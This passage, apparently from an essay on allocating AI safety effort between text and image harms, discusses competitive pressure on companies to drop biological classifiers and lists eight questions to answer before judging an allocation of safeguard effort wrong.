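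Competition can make this worse. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each AI company can save money by dropping its biological classifiers, though all would be safer if everyone kept them. Amodei also thinks competition can help, because good practices attract job candidates and rivals then copy those practices. Where that isn't enough, laws and liability can make companies bear more of the harm. This could increase total safety effort, which a debate over dividing a fixed amount between text and images leaves out.

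### Questions to answer first

Before calling an allocation wrong, an assessor should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who controls the effort, and could they actually move it to the neglected surface?
2. Does the harm count show what would happen without safeguards, or only what got past them?
3. Which specific safeguard would the additional effort pay for, and what did it achieve where someone has already used it?
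4. How many blocked users would succeed with another tool, and how high would that share have to be to change the answer?
5. If the case depends on a rare catastrophe, at what probability would the ranking reverse, and do informed forecasters fall on both sides of it?
6. What rate of exchange between deaths, money and sexual abuse does the comparison use, and would the victims' share of the effort change much under another reasonable rate?
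7. Would the conclusion survive if the least visible harm were twice as large as the count?
8. Would it do more good to increase the total effort than to move what there is?
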